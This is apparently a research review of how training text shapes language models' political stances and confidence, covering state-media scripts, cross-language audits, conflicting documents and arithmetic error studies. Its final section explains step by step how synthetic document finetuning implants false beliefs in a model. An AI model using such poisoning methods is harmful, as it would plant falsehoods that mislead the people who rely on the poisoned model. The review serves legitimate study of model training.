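A model that completes a phrase has very probably trained on it, but doesn't necessarily favor the view it expresses. The ordinary web phrases that models completed include a standard disclaimer that a website does not endorse the views in an article it reprints. Completing this disclaimer does not show that the models have a position on reprinted articles.

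### Adding the scripts to a model

The third study is the only one of the six that changes the training text and observes the result. Waight and colleagues started from Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

| Added text | How it compares with the scripted news |
|---|---|
| Scripted news | – |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers | Matched on broad topic, year and length |
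| General web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media | Matched on length only |

The team trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then briefly trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had been trained on the instructions but not the Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the Chinese text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time.

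After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, its win rate was almost 80%. All three kinds of text raised the rate above half, scripted news the most. Answers to questions about other countries changed much less. Training on the Chinese scripts also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. Repeating the whole experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

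The most informative comparison is between scripted and unscripted news. Both come from the same group of newspapers, in the same language and under the same government's control, so none of these can explain why the scripts had a larger effect. One possible reason is that different newspapers print the same scripts in nearly the same words. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text with consistent phrasing, which the agreement view also predicts. But their experiment did not vary consistency separately, and repetition alone could have the same effect.

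A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, but not by how much. An 80% rate could come from complete reversals or from slightly warmer adjectives. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, on its own, reflected positively on its subject. They found the same ordering, so at least some answers changed enough to get a different rating. They did not measure the models' confidence.

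### One question in two languages

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, but they can ask the same question in two languages. A model answering in Chinese draws more on Chinese text, so if Chinese state media has influenced it, its Chinese answers should be more favorable to China's government than its English ones.

Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which one came from the Chinese prompt. The assistants chose that answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries and leaders, they chose it as more favourable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. But this is an average across subjects, and the answer to the Chinese prompt tended to be clearly more favourable to some and clearly less favourable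 to others.

The team then extended the comparison to four models and 828 questions about six countries, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. On questions about China, the Chinese answer was more favourable than the English one in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. So the difference between languages did not shrink in the more capable models of the time. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English.

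Because people might not ask chatbots questions like "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?", the fifth study also used 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. In a sample of conversations about Chinese politics, 30% of users wanted information or an opinion, and about half wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay. A slant could therefore reach people who read that writing but never asked the model anything.

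The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so one government's media policy could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. The team compared answers in the national language with answers in English, using 4,941 prompts, about 134 for each country. The less free a country's press was on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. For countries with the freest media, two of the models showed little difference and the other two were slightly more negative in the national language.

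The models in these audits are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a repeat with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries that still found the relation with press freedom. The audits recorded only which of two answers was more favourable, so none of them measured confidence.

### Language and topic as alternative explanations

People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whatever the government does. The experiment with Llama 2 gives this objection some support, since general Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China. But the state influences those pages too, because censorship removes criticism, and researchers can't detect missing text by matching scripted sentences. This comparison doesn't show how much of the shift comes from patriotism and how much from missing criticism.

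The 37-country study addresses part of the objection. If national feeling were the whole explanation, answers in Danish should be about as favorable to Denmark as answers in Vietnamese are to Vietnam, and the relation with press freedom suggests that they aren't. But countries with less press freedom differ from the others in many ways. For example, some of their languages have little text online, so a single institution could supply a large share of it. Scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the sample also includes small languages from freer countries, such as Icelandic and Estonian. Waight and colleagues still call the result correlational.

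*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar inference from language, with less evidence. It tested five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues, found that changing the language was particularly effective at changing a model's stance, and took this as a sign that pretraining data plays a key role. But post-training can also differ between languages, and a difference between languages doesn't show who wrote the text behind it. In a small supplementary study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models through language in much the same way as state media. The pattern is therefore evidence of a dominant source in a language, which may or may not be propaganda.

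Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation, even between scripted and unscripted news. The team sorted articles into categories as broad as "local politics" and accepted any pair from the same category and year. A script about a Party congress could therefore be paired with an ordinary report on a city council. Scripts probably name national leaders more often, and text that names leaders may affect a model's answers about them more, regardless of who commissioned it.

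*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides a more tightly controlled test. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues trained models on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. They used the same 52,304 articles from each, so the language, subjects and general format stayed the same. The models then debated political propositions with simulated users, and other models judged whether the debating models accepted each user's argument. Without this training, the models were more receptive to left-leaning users. Training on these corpora could largely erase or reverse that preference.

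Both sources are encyclopedias, so a corpus evidently doesn't need editorials or comment threads to change whose arguments a model accepts. The experiment doesn't identify which difference between the encyclopedias caused the change, since they may differ in the facts they select as well as in how they word them. It also doesn't measure certainty. Accepting an argument is related to resistance to challenge, one of the usual measures of certainty, but a model that yields to left-leaning users and holds out against right-leaning ones may be equally sure of its answer in both conversations.

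### Further training as a stand-in for pretraining

Feng's, Chu's and Waight's teams all further trained finished models on their text, which takes less compute than training from scratch on different mixtures. The two methods differ in ways that partly cancel out.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that text from late in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text, which gave their scripts an advantage over everything Llama 2 had been trained on before. The scripts were also not mixed with documents giving other accounts, as they would be throughout training on a real corpus. Controlled experiments with contradictory documents could test how models respond to such conflicts. Finally, Llama 2 had learned so little Chinese that the scripts had few existing tendencies in the language to overcome.

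Other features of the design make a large effect less likely. The training examples were at most 512 tokens long, so 64,000 of them contain no more than 33 million tokens, whereas full pretraining uses trillions. The team also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. In Feng's results, most of RoBERTa's scores changed little, which suggests that established leanings are hard to shift in this way.

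The scripts' effect also depends on post-training. It was weaker when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the English instructions translated into Chinese. Commercial assistants receive instructions in many languages, so the main result probably overstates what the same text would do to one of them. It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive a full course of post-training. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's stance, and which of the three types changes it most, but its 80% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model.

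### Favourable answers and sure answers

None of these studies set out to measure confidence, but it would be wrong to say that their scores leave it out. A model that kept its position and merely became surer of it could get a different score in every one of the main studies:

| Study | What the score records | How sureness alone could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Agreement with political statements, in four grades | "Agree" becomes "strongly agree" |
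| Chu and colleagues | Probability of an answer word, relative to the unadapted model | The model gives more probability to a word it already preferred |
| Ceron and colleagues | Average agreement over many samples and statements | The model repeats the same answer more consistently |
| Waight and colleagues | Which of two answers is more favourable | A favourable answer loses its hedge |

A complete reversal, like RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03, must involve a change of side. Smaller shifts could be changes in stance, confidence, or both. Ceron and colleagues come closest to a usable measure of confidence, because their score partly reflects agreement between samples. But they also average over different statements, so a score near zero on migration might mean that a model responds inconsistently to every statement, or that it consistently accepts half of them and rejects the rest.

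Two sets of sample answers from Waight's experiment show how stance and sureness can come apart:

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with no hedge | Yes, "to a certain extent" |
| General web pages | Yes, with no hedge | Yes, with no hedge |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but with some problems |
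| Scripted news | No, with no hedge | Yes, with no hedge |

Training on the state's scripts reversed the model's answer about autocracy but left it as blunt as before. The original model's answer about elections already took the favourable side, but it included a hedge that disappeared after training. A judge looking for the answer that reflects better on China would prefer the script-trained model's answer both times, so the win rate would count both changes the same way. The hedge also disappeared after training on general web pages, so its loss can't be attributed to the scripts. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the win rate doesn't measure certainty.

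The question sets also mix settled and contested matters. Waight's questions about China range from whether the country is an autocracy, on which political scientists broadly agree, to whether Mao Zedong was a great leader, which depends heavily on values. The main results pool these questions, so the overall figure would look the same whether one-sided text made a model overconfident only where experts disagree or only where they agree.

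In the closest thing to a test on settled facts, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa and its four left- and right-leaning versions to label political statements as true or false, using verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Overall accuracy changed little, from 88.8% for the original to 86.0% for the least accurate version, which had been trained on right-leaning Reddit text. But the versions' mistakes matched their political leanings. For example, the right-leaning versions labeled a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime as true, and the left-leaning versions did the same with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. The original model labeled both claims false.

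So partisan text can change which factual claims a model accepts, even after training on the correct verdicts. Feng and colleagues report only the labels, and a model that barely accepted the claim about crime would get the same label as one that was certain of it. Waight's team saved ten copies of the model for each kind of text, so they could measure how confident each copy is without more training. They could ask every copy whether China is an autocracy and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then do the same for questions on which experts are divided.

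## Which version does a model learn when its documents disagree?

In the Llama 2 experiment, hardly any accounts competed with the Chinese scripts, but an ordinary pretraining corpus is full of competing accounts. Two obituaries give the same singer different birthplaces, or one web page recommends a diet for arthritis and another calls it useless. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when training documents give incompatible answers to the same question. To learn what determines which answer a model learns, they train models on contradictions they have written themselves, so they can control how many documents support each answer.

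### How often a fact appears

The simplest possibility is that the model learns the more common version. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 simple facts in 12 languages, repeating the test throughout its pretraining. They estimated how common each fact was by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris. Late in training, the probability of correct recall correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of that count, so going from 100 to 1,000 documents helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

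They also tried to predict recall using a single cut-off in the number of documents. For English facts, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction 82% of the time. The model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate.

Frequency also affects how a model stores facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of relation, such as a country and its largest city. For each, they tested whether a single simple calculation could turn the model's internal representation of any subject into that of its object. The calculation's success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together. It worked reliably once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data,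 2,000 times in GPT-J's, and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's. Whether those appearances came early or late in training made no difference.

Extra documents bring diminishing returns when researchers add false facts to a finished model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B accepted 8% of 40 false facts after training on one document for each, 28% after 100 documents and 32% after 500.

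Counting shared mentions works well for capitals, but it would work badly for disputed claims because, like a keyword search, it doesn't show which side a document takes. These correlations also compare different facts, so they don't show which version a model learns when two versions of the same fact are equally common.

### Equal counts in different styles

Li and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests of that case. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two incompatible sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote the two sets in different styles. In their examples, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style text and in Paris, "once upon a time", in the novel-style text. Each set of details appeared in five biographies, so neither was more common.

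After further training LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies, they gave it pairs of short statements, one matching style $A$'s version and one matching style $B$'s. The preference score is the share of pairs in which the model assigned more probability to $A$'s version:

$$\text{Pr}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(p(s_A^i) > p(s_B^i)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $p$ is the model's probability for a statement, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If style made no difference, the score would be about 50%.

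| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |

The scores for newspapers against scientific reports and for social media against novels were both close to 50%, so the split was between formal and casual writing. A match in style between the test statements and the documents didn't explain the split. When the team rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time.

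The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. It was weaker in two Chinese models, at 57.2% and 60.1%.

The averages don't show how much the results vary between kinds of detail. The newspaper version beat the novel's on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The score also leaves out margins, so it shows which version a model favours but not by how much.

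### Giving an invented newspaper a record

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented two sets of newspaper names, so that a model could not have already learned their reputations. They began biographies with "According to" and one of the names, and divided the data into two parts.

For people in the first group, each set of newspapers gave its own version of the details, and further biographies with no named source repeated one version or the other. The researchers varied the split among these unsourced biographies to control how often the rest of the data agreed with each set. For people in the second group, the model was trained on only one biography from each set. Any preference for one set's version of the second group therefore had to come from how often the unsourced biographies agreed with that set about the first group.

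When the supporting biographies were split 5 to 5, the preference score for the second group stayed close to 0.5. The score was higher with more uneven splits, and with a 9 to 1 split it kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data. The same thing happened when the only clue was a volume number above or below 1,000, so the model could use a numerical pattern as well as a name.

The team then applied the method to LLaMA-2's existing preference for newspapers over novels. Equal support for both removed this preference, and a 9 to 1 split in favour of the novels reversed it. This is good evidence for the consistency hypothesis, that a model gives more weight to kinds of text that have agreed with the rest of its data, but it only covers further training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not pretrain a model on selected data to test whether the original preference arose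 the same way.

A small theoretical model helps to explain why predicting text would produce this behaviour. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained simple networks on sequences that each contain two statements. With probability $\rho$, both statements are correct. Otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first statement which kind of sequence it has can predict the second one better, and in the idealised case the saving is

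$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per sequence. That is a full bit when half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The trained networks became less sure of the second statement after a false first one. "Correct" here means only the version that is usual in the training data, so the networks learned to recognise documents that depart from the majority.

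Real documents do cluster in this way, though perhaps only slightly. In the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues used, annotators had labelled 2.09% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are a loose stand-in for errors.

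If pretraining works as in Li's experiment, a model would give more weight to a partisan outlet's disputed claims when the outlet gets football scores and election dates right. None of these studies tested this.

### When every source makes different mistakes

A model can give the right answer even when most of its documents are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a fictional world of people, countries and occupations, and simulated experts who wrote about it. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. The team continued training GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs from these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

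The model was more accurate than the experts when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to theirs. Suppose 20 of 100 experts name the right capital and the other 80 split their votes evenly among 40 wrong cities. The right city gets 20% of the votes and each wrong one gets 2%. A model that copied these shares exactly would rank the right city first but give it a probability of only 0.20.

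So when documents disagree in many directions, a model can learn the right answer but have low confidence in it, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell. Abreu and colleagues add that people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions. When they do, their wrong answers cluster and a majority vote fails. A model can still do well in that case if people write more about what they know, because better-informed documents then outnumber the others on each topic.

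### A fair measure of preference

The voting example also shows a flaw in the usual test of whether training favours the truth. Researchers commonly check whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than a single wrong answer. Krestnikov showed that this comparison overstates the model's preference for the right answer whenever a mistake can take more than one form.

Take a corpus in which half the solutions to each type of problem are right and half are wrong, and suppose that a wrong solution can end in any of four answers. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/4, or 0.125:

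| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the right answer beats one wrong answer | 0.5 against 0.125 | 100% |
| Right answer's share of the two probabilities | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) | 80% |
| Right answer's share when all four wrong answers count | 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) | 50% |

The model has no preference for the truth, yet the first two lines suggest a strong one. Krestnikov therefore adds up every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

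$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{false}_i)}$$

If right and wrong solutions are equally common and there are $N$ equally likely wrong answers, a model that follows frequency gives each wrong answer a probability of $0.5/N$. These sum to 0.5 whatever $N$ is, so the model scores exactly 50%. It scores the same if it has memorised the particular wrong answer in the corpus and gives it the whole 0.5. With $K$ wrong solutions for each right one, the baseline becomes $1/(K+1)$. Only a score above the baseline shows that training favoured the right answer beyond its frequency.

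### Random errors and a single false rule

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random or coherent errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, and the error in the next problem would be unrelated. A coherent error comes from one false rule, applied every time. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, the answer is 2x + 5.

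| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: right answer beats the wrong one | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent error: aggregate share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned the right answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than the answer's frequency alone would predict. In the pairwise comparison, the right answer was 37 points above an even split. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, at that size with a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution.

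The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors, because small models put some probability on answers that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen no errors gave the right answer only 64.1% of the probability, while the largest of the four gave it 99.7%. On the second corpus, the right answer already had an advantage at 12 million parameters.

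Against the single false rule, the right answer had no advantage at any of these model sizes. On problems kept out of training, the right answer's share ranged from 49.3% to 52.4% across models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, close to what frequency alone would give. Even when the two solutions had the same length, its share was slightly below 50%.

An experiment with ordinary prose led to the same conclusion. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text gave the original more probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they favored the consistently false version at least as often as the original. The pairwise comparison is fair here because each paragraph has only one altered version.

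The models' written answers differed more than their probabilities did. When asked to solve problems, the largest of the four original models got 52.8% right after training on random errors and 35.5% right after training on the false rule. Part of that gap arises because a right answer needs less probability to rank first when the remaining probability is split among several wrong answers.

### Errors that a model can predict

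Unlike random errors, a false rule allows only one wrong answer per problem, and a model can predict that answer. To separate these two effects, Krestnikov tested the right answer against a fixed list of about 17 or 18 wrong answers and varied how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen from that list. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, so a number ending in 3 might always give a product that was 7 too large.

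When the choice was random, the right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When one digit determined the error, the share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. Basing the error on two or three digits made the pattern harder to learn and brought the share back close to 50%.

The right answer's share was only 43%, but it was still more probable than the particular error the corpus used. In the model with 474 million parameters, it held about 65% of their combined probability. A rough calculation from the averages gives the right answer 43% of the total, the expected error 23%, and the other answers on the list a third. The low share may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a preference for falsehood. Krestnikov had deleted the trained models and couldn't check this. The two corpora also contained different problems.

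Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims made in an earlier version of the paper. The first was that a false system does worse against the truth the more complicated it is. Going from one false rule to two seemed to support this, because the right answer's wins in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%. But the right answer's aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from dividing the wrong answers between two rules. The second claim was that coherent errors beat the truth, but they did so because their solutions were shorter. The third was that models of every size favour the truth over random errors.

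One rule was an exception to the finding about coherent errors. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. Models still preferred the right answer to this consistent error, 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Mixing one false step with several true ones may matter, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation.

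When Krestnikov tied the problems to checks in other areas of mathematics, the right answer beat a coherent error in 70.9% of pairs in the smallest model, up from 47.2% without the checks, and in 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. Perhaps a consistent falsehood keeps its share only while little else in the text depends on the truth. The evidence comes only from pairwise comparisons, and Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share.

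### Unequal counts

Most public disputes don't split evenly. With a single false rule, the smallest model followed the majority closely:

| Correct and false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model favours the false one |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% and 60% | 72.2% |
| 30% and 70% | 85.3% |
| 20% and 80% | 90.4% |

Like Li's preference score, these figures ignore margins and do not measure confidence.

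Random errors did much less damage when they were in the majority. When the model with 86 million parameters was trained on four different errors for each right solution, it gave the right answer a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. If the four errors split the rest equally, each would have about 16%, and the right answer would still come first. The two results come from models of different sizes, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that when wrong documents outnumber right ones four to one, whether a model answers correctly may depend on whether the wrong documents agree.

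### Both versions can remain

Other experiments found that a model can keep both versions instead of settling on one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave four models two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for the person's university or employer. The models gave the second version for between 486 and 503 of the people, close to the half expected by chance.

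Pham and colleagues also measured how spread out the models' probabilities were, an indicator of confidence. They compared each model with a twin trained without the contradictory biographies. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction after each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both twins' predictions grew steadily more confident until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the twin trained without contradictions became almost certain, while the other's became less confident. All four models showed this pattern.

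Contradictory documents made these models less confident, which was justified because nothing in the data favoured either version. Removing the second biography made a model nearly certain of the first. The agreement view predicts this result for one-sided text, and the model would presumably be just as certain if the remaining biography were the false one.

When a model has already learned one version of a fact, training it on a conflicting version can leave the first intact. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained two models on false capitals for 12 countries, repeating each one 128 times. Both models then favoured the false capital for all 12 countries when tested directly. But in 300 rounds of a guessing game that depended on the same capitals, the Llama model used the correct capital 272 times and the false one 3 times, while the Gemma model used the correct one 205 times and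 the false one 26 times. The direct test alone would have suggested that the models had fully accepted the false capitals.

The same can happen without any deliberate falsehood when facts change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that can name the current holder of a position but give a former one by default. One likely reason is that years of documents name the former one, though the order of training may matter too. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence and could then tell from its internal activity, with about 90% accuracy, whether it had learned about something early or late. They suggest that this trace of training order could affect how models handle conflicting data, but did not test whether it does.

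### From arithmetic to opinion

None of these experiments used real opinions, so any conclusions about opinions are inferences. The most useful lesson may be that scattered errors weaken one another on some questions but not others.

A model might be trained on 100 documents about why the planet has warmed. Fifty attribute the warming to human emissions, and ten each attribute it to the sun, ocean cycles, volcanoes, growing cities and faulty thermometers. If the model's answers followed these frequencies, it would answer "What caused the warming?" with emissions 50% of the time and with each of the other explanations 10% of the time. But it would answer "Did people cause the warming?" with "yes" and "no" equally often, because the other five explanations would all count towards "no".

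The second question resembles Krestnikov's aggregate share because it adds the wrong answers together. If the nine-point advantage carried over, "yes" would get about 59%, which is low for a question on which scientists agree. Disagreement among people who reject the conclusion would therefore help a model name the right cause much more than it would help it express the right level of confidence. Researchers could test this by asking existing models both forms of the question and comparing the probabilities.

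Errors are even less likely to cancel out when documents repeat the same talking points. If all fifty dissenting documents blamed the sun, both questions would end in a tie, as with a single false rule. Scripted news comes close to this case because many newspapers print it in nearly the same words. The number of copies also matters, since a coherent error needs only a modest majority to become a model's usual answer.

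Arithmetic and invented biographies are both weak proxies for public controversy. The right answer in arithmetic follows from rules that also help with many other problems, so a model has an independent way to reach it. Few claims about politics or diet follow from such rules. An invented birthplace is unrelated to anything else, so a model can only go by the number and kind of documents that state it. Claims about vaccines fall somewhere in between, since they depend on facts about disease and statistics that a corpus also covers.

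Real documents may also describe an opposing view at length in order to reject it, as a newspaper column might, whereas the documents in these experiments only state their own version. In a dispute about values, nobody can say which answer belongs on the top line of Krestnikov's formula. Krestnikov leaves open how models handle competing bodies of real-world knowledge.

DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, gets somewhat closer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes its three types of fact: those that are fixed, those that change over time, and those that are disputable because they depend on one's viewpoint. According to Pham and colleagues, earlier work with the dataset found that models were less certain about the disputable facts than about the fixed ones, as one would expect if contradictory documents lower confidence.

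Pham and colleagues trained models on altered facts from DynamicQA and found the resulting conflicts harder to manipulate than invented ones. Replacing one layer's activity with that of the twin model changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 58.6% of invented conflicts but only 27.4% of those from DynamicQA. They attribute the difference partly to pretraining, in which the competing answers had already appeared an unknown number of times.

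Lower certainty did not make models easier to mislead. Their probabilities showed that they were less sure of facts that change or depend on viewpoint than of facts that never change. But when researchers put a false statement in the prompt, models adopted it more readily for the facts that never change.

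## Do tone, source and hedging in the training text matter?

When a newspaper and a novel named different cities as someone's birthplace, the models in Li and colleagues' experiments usually followed the newspaper. This shows which claim a model follows when styles compete, but not whether it learns a single claim better in one style than in another. Testing that requires keeping the claim the same and changing its tone, the source it names, or how firmly it is worded.

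Doing this across a whole pretraining corpus would mean rewriting a vast amount of text. Researchers have instead written thousands of documents about one false claim and trained a finished model on them.

### How researchers implant a claim

The method is synthetic document finetuning. For *Believe It or Not*, researchers used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the assistant Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. The procedure runs as follows:

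1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes particular documents of each kind and writes them.
3. The language model criticises each document and revises it.
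4. The researchers put a short marker at the top of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model sees the marker but doesn't learn to produce it. Without these two measures, it tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. They train the assistant on 40,000 of the documents and 40,000 web pages, using next-token prediction as in pretraining.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model is trained on about 20 million tokens about a single claim. Answers typically began to favour the false version after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The documents resemble pretraining text, but the model trained on them has already been through post-training.

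### Which claims held

A model might repeat an implanted claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers tested what they call "belief depth" in three ways.

The researchers first checked whether the implanted claim affected answers to questions that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Next they challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a passage that supported the claim, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input.

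They also ran a stricter probe test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 true claims and 20 false ones. They trained these probes on implanted claims as well as ordinary ones, so the probes could pick up any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths.

| Kind of claim | Example | Behaviour under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed every false claim |
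| Event within the period the data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected them |

Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was initially. The probability the original model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions explained roughly 60% of the variation in results on most tests.

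The gravity claim shows why one test is not enough. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Longer reasoning made little difference overall. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases, even when told to look for contradictions.

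These scores mostly measure how often answers side with the false version, leaving out ambiguous answers. They don't measure the probability the model assigns to the claim. Maintaining an answer through four turns of argument is some evidence of confidence, but a model could do so whether it was 70% or 99% sure. All the claims were about matters of fact. The researchers did not implant opinions about values, which they list as a limitation.

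### Rewriting the documents

An appendix to the study comes closer to isolating the effect of how the text is written. In one experiment, the researchers started with poor drafts that contradicted the description in places, referred to the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the drafts with a different aim each time. Making the drafts more consistent, or making them state the claim more clearly and directly, raised belief in the claim substantially. Making them more realistic raised it much less.

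Of the results here, the benefit of directness comes closest to showing that firm wording has an effect. But a document that supports a claim more directly may also state it more often, so repetition could explain the benefit.

In a second experiment, Claude rewrote the finished documents in four ways. Three versions worked equally well: one attributed the content to well-known people and institutions, one to believable invented ones, and one to nobody in particular. The fourth replaced technical language with a layperson's, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to compare highly technical descriptions of the true and false worlds. Technical language may carry some authority, or the training text may just no longer have matched the vocabulary of the test. The plainer versions also tended to be more generic.

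The researchers also tried plain expository text, which explains the false claim but isn't written as a news story or a textbook chapter. Of the formats they tested, it is the closest to an encyclopedia entry. The varied documents worked better, even with the same number of tokens. Variety may be part of the reason, because in a separate comparison, using more kinds of document greatly improved performance on indirect questions about the claim, though it made little difference on direct ones. So a claim that appears in many settings may influence a model more widely than the same claim repeated in a neutral voice.

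Disclaimers had surprisingly little effect. The researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Labelling each document a "fake document from Makebelievistan" also had little or no effect. The model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still led it to believe their claims.

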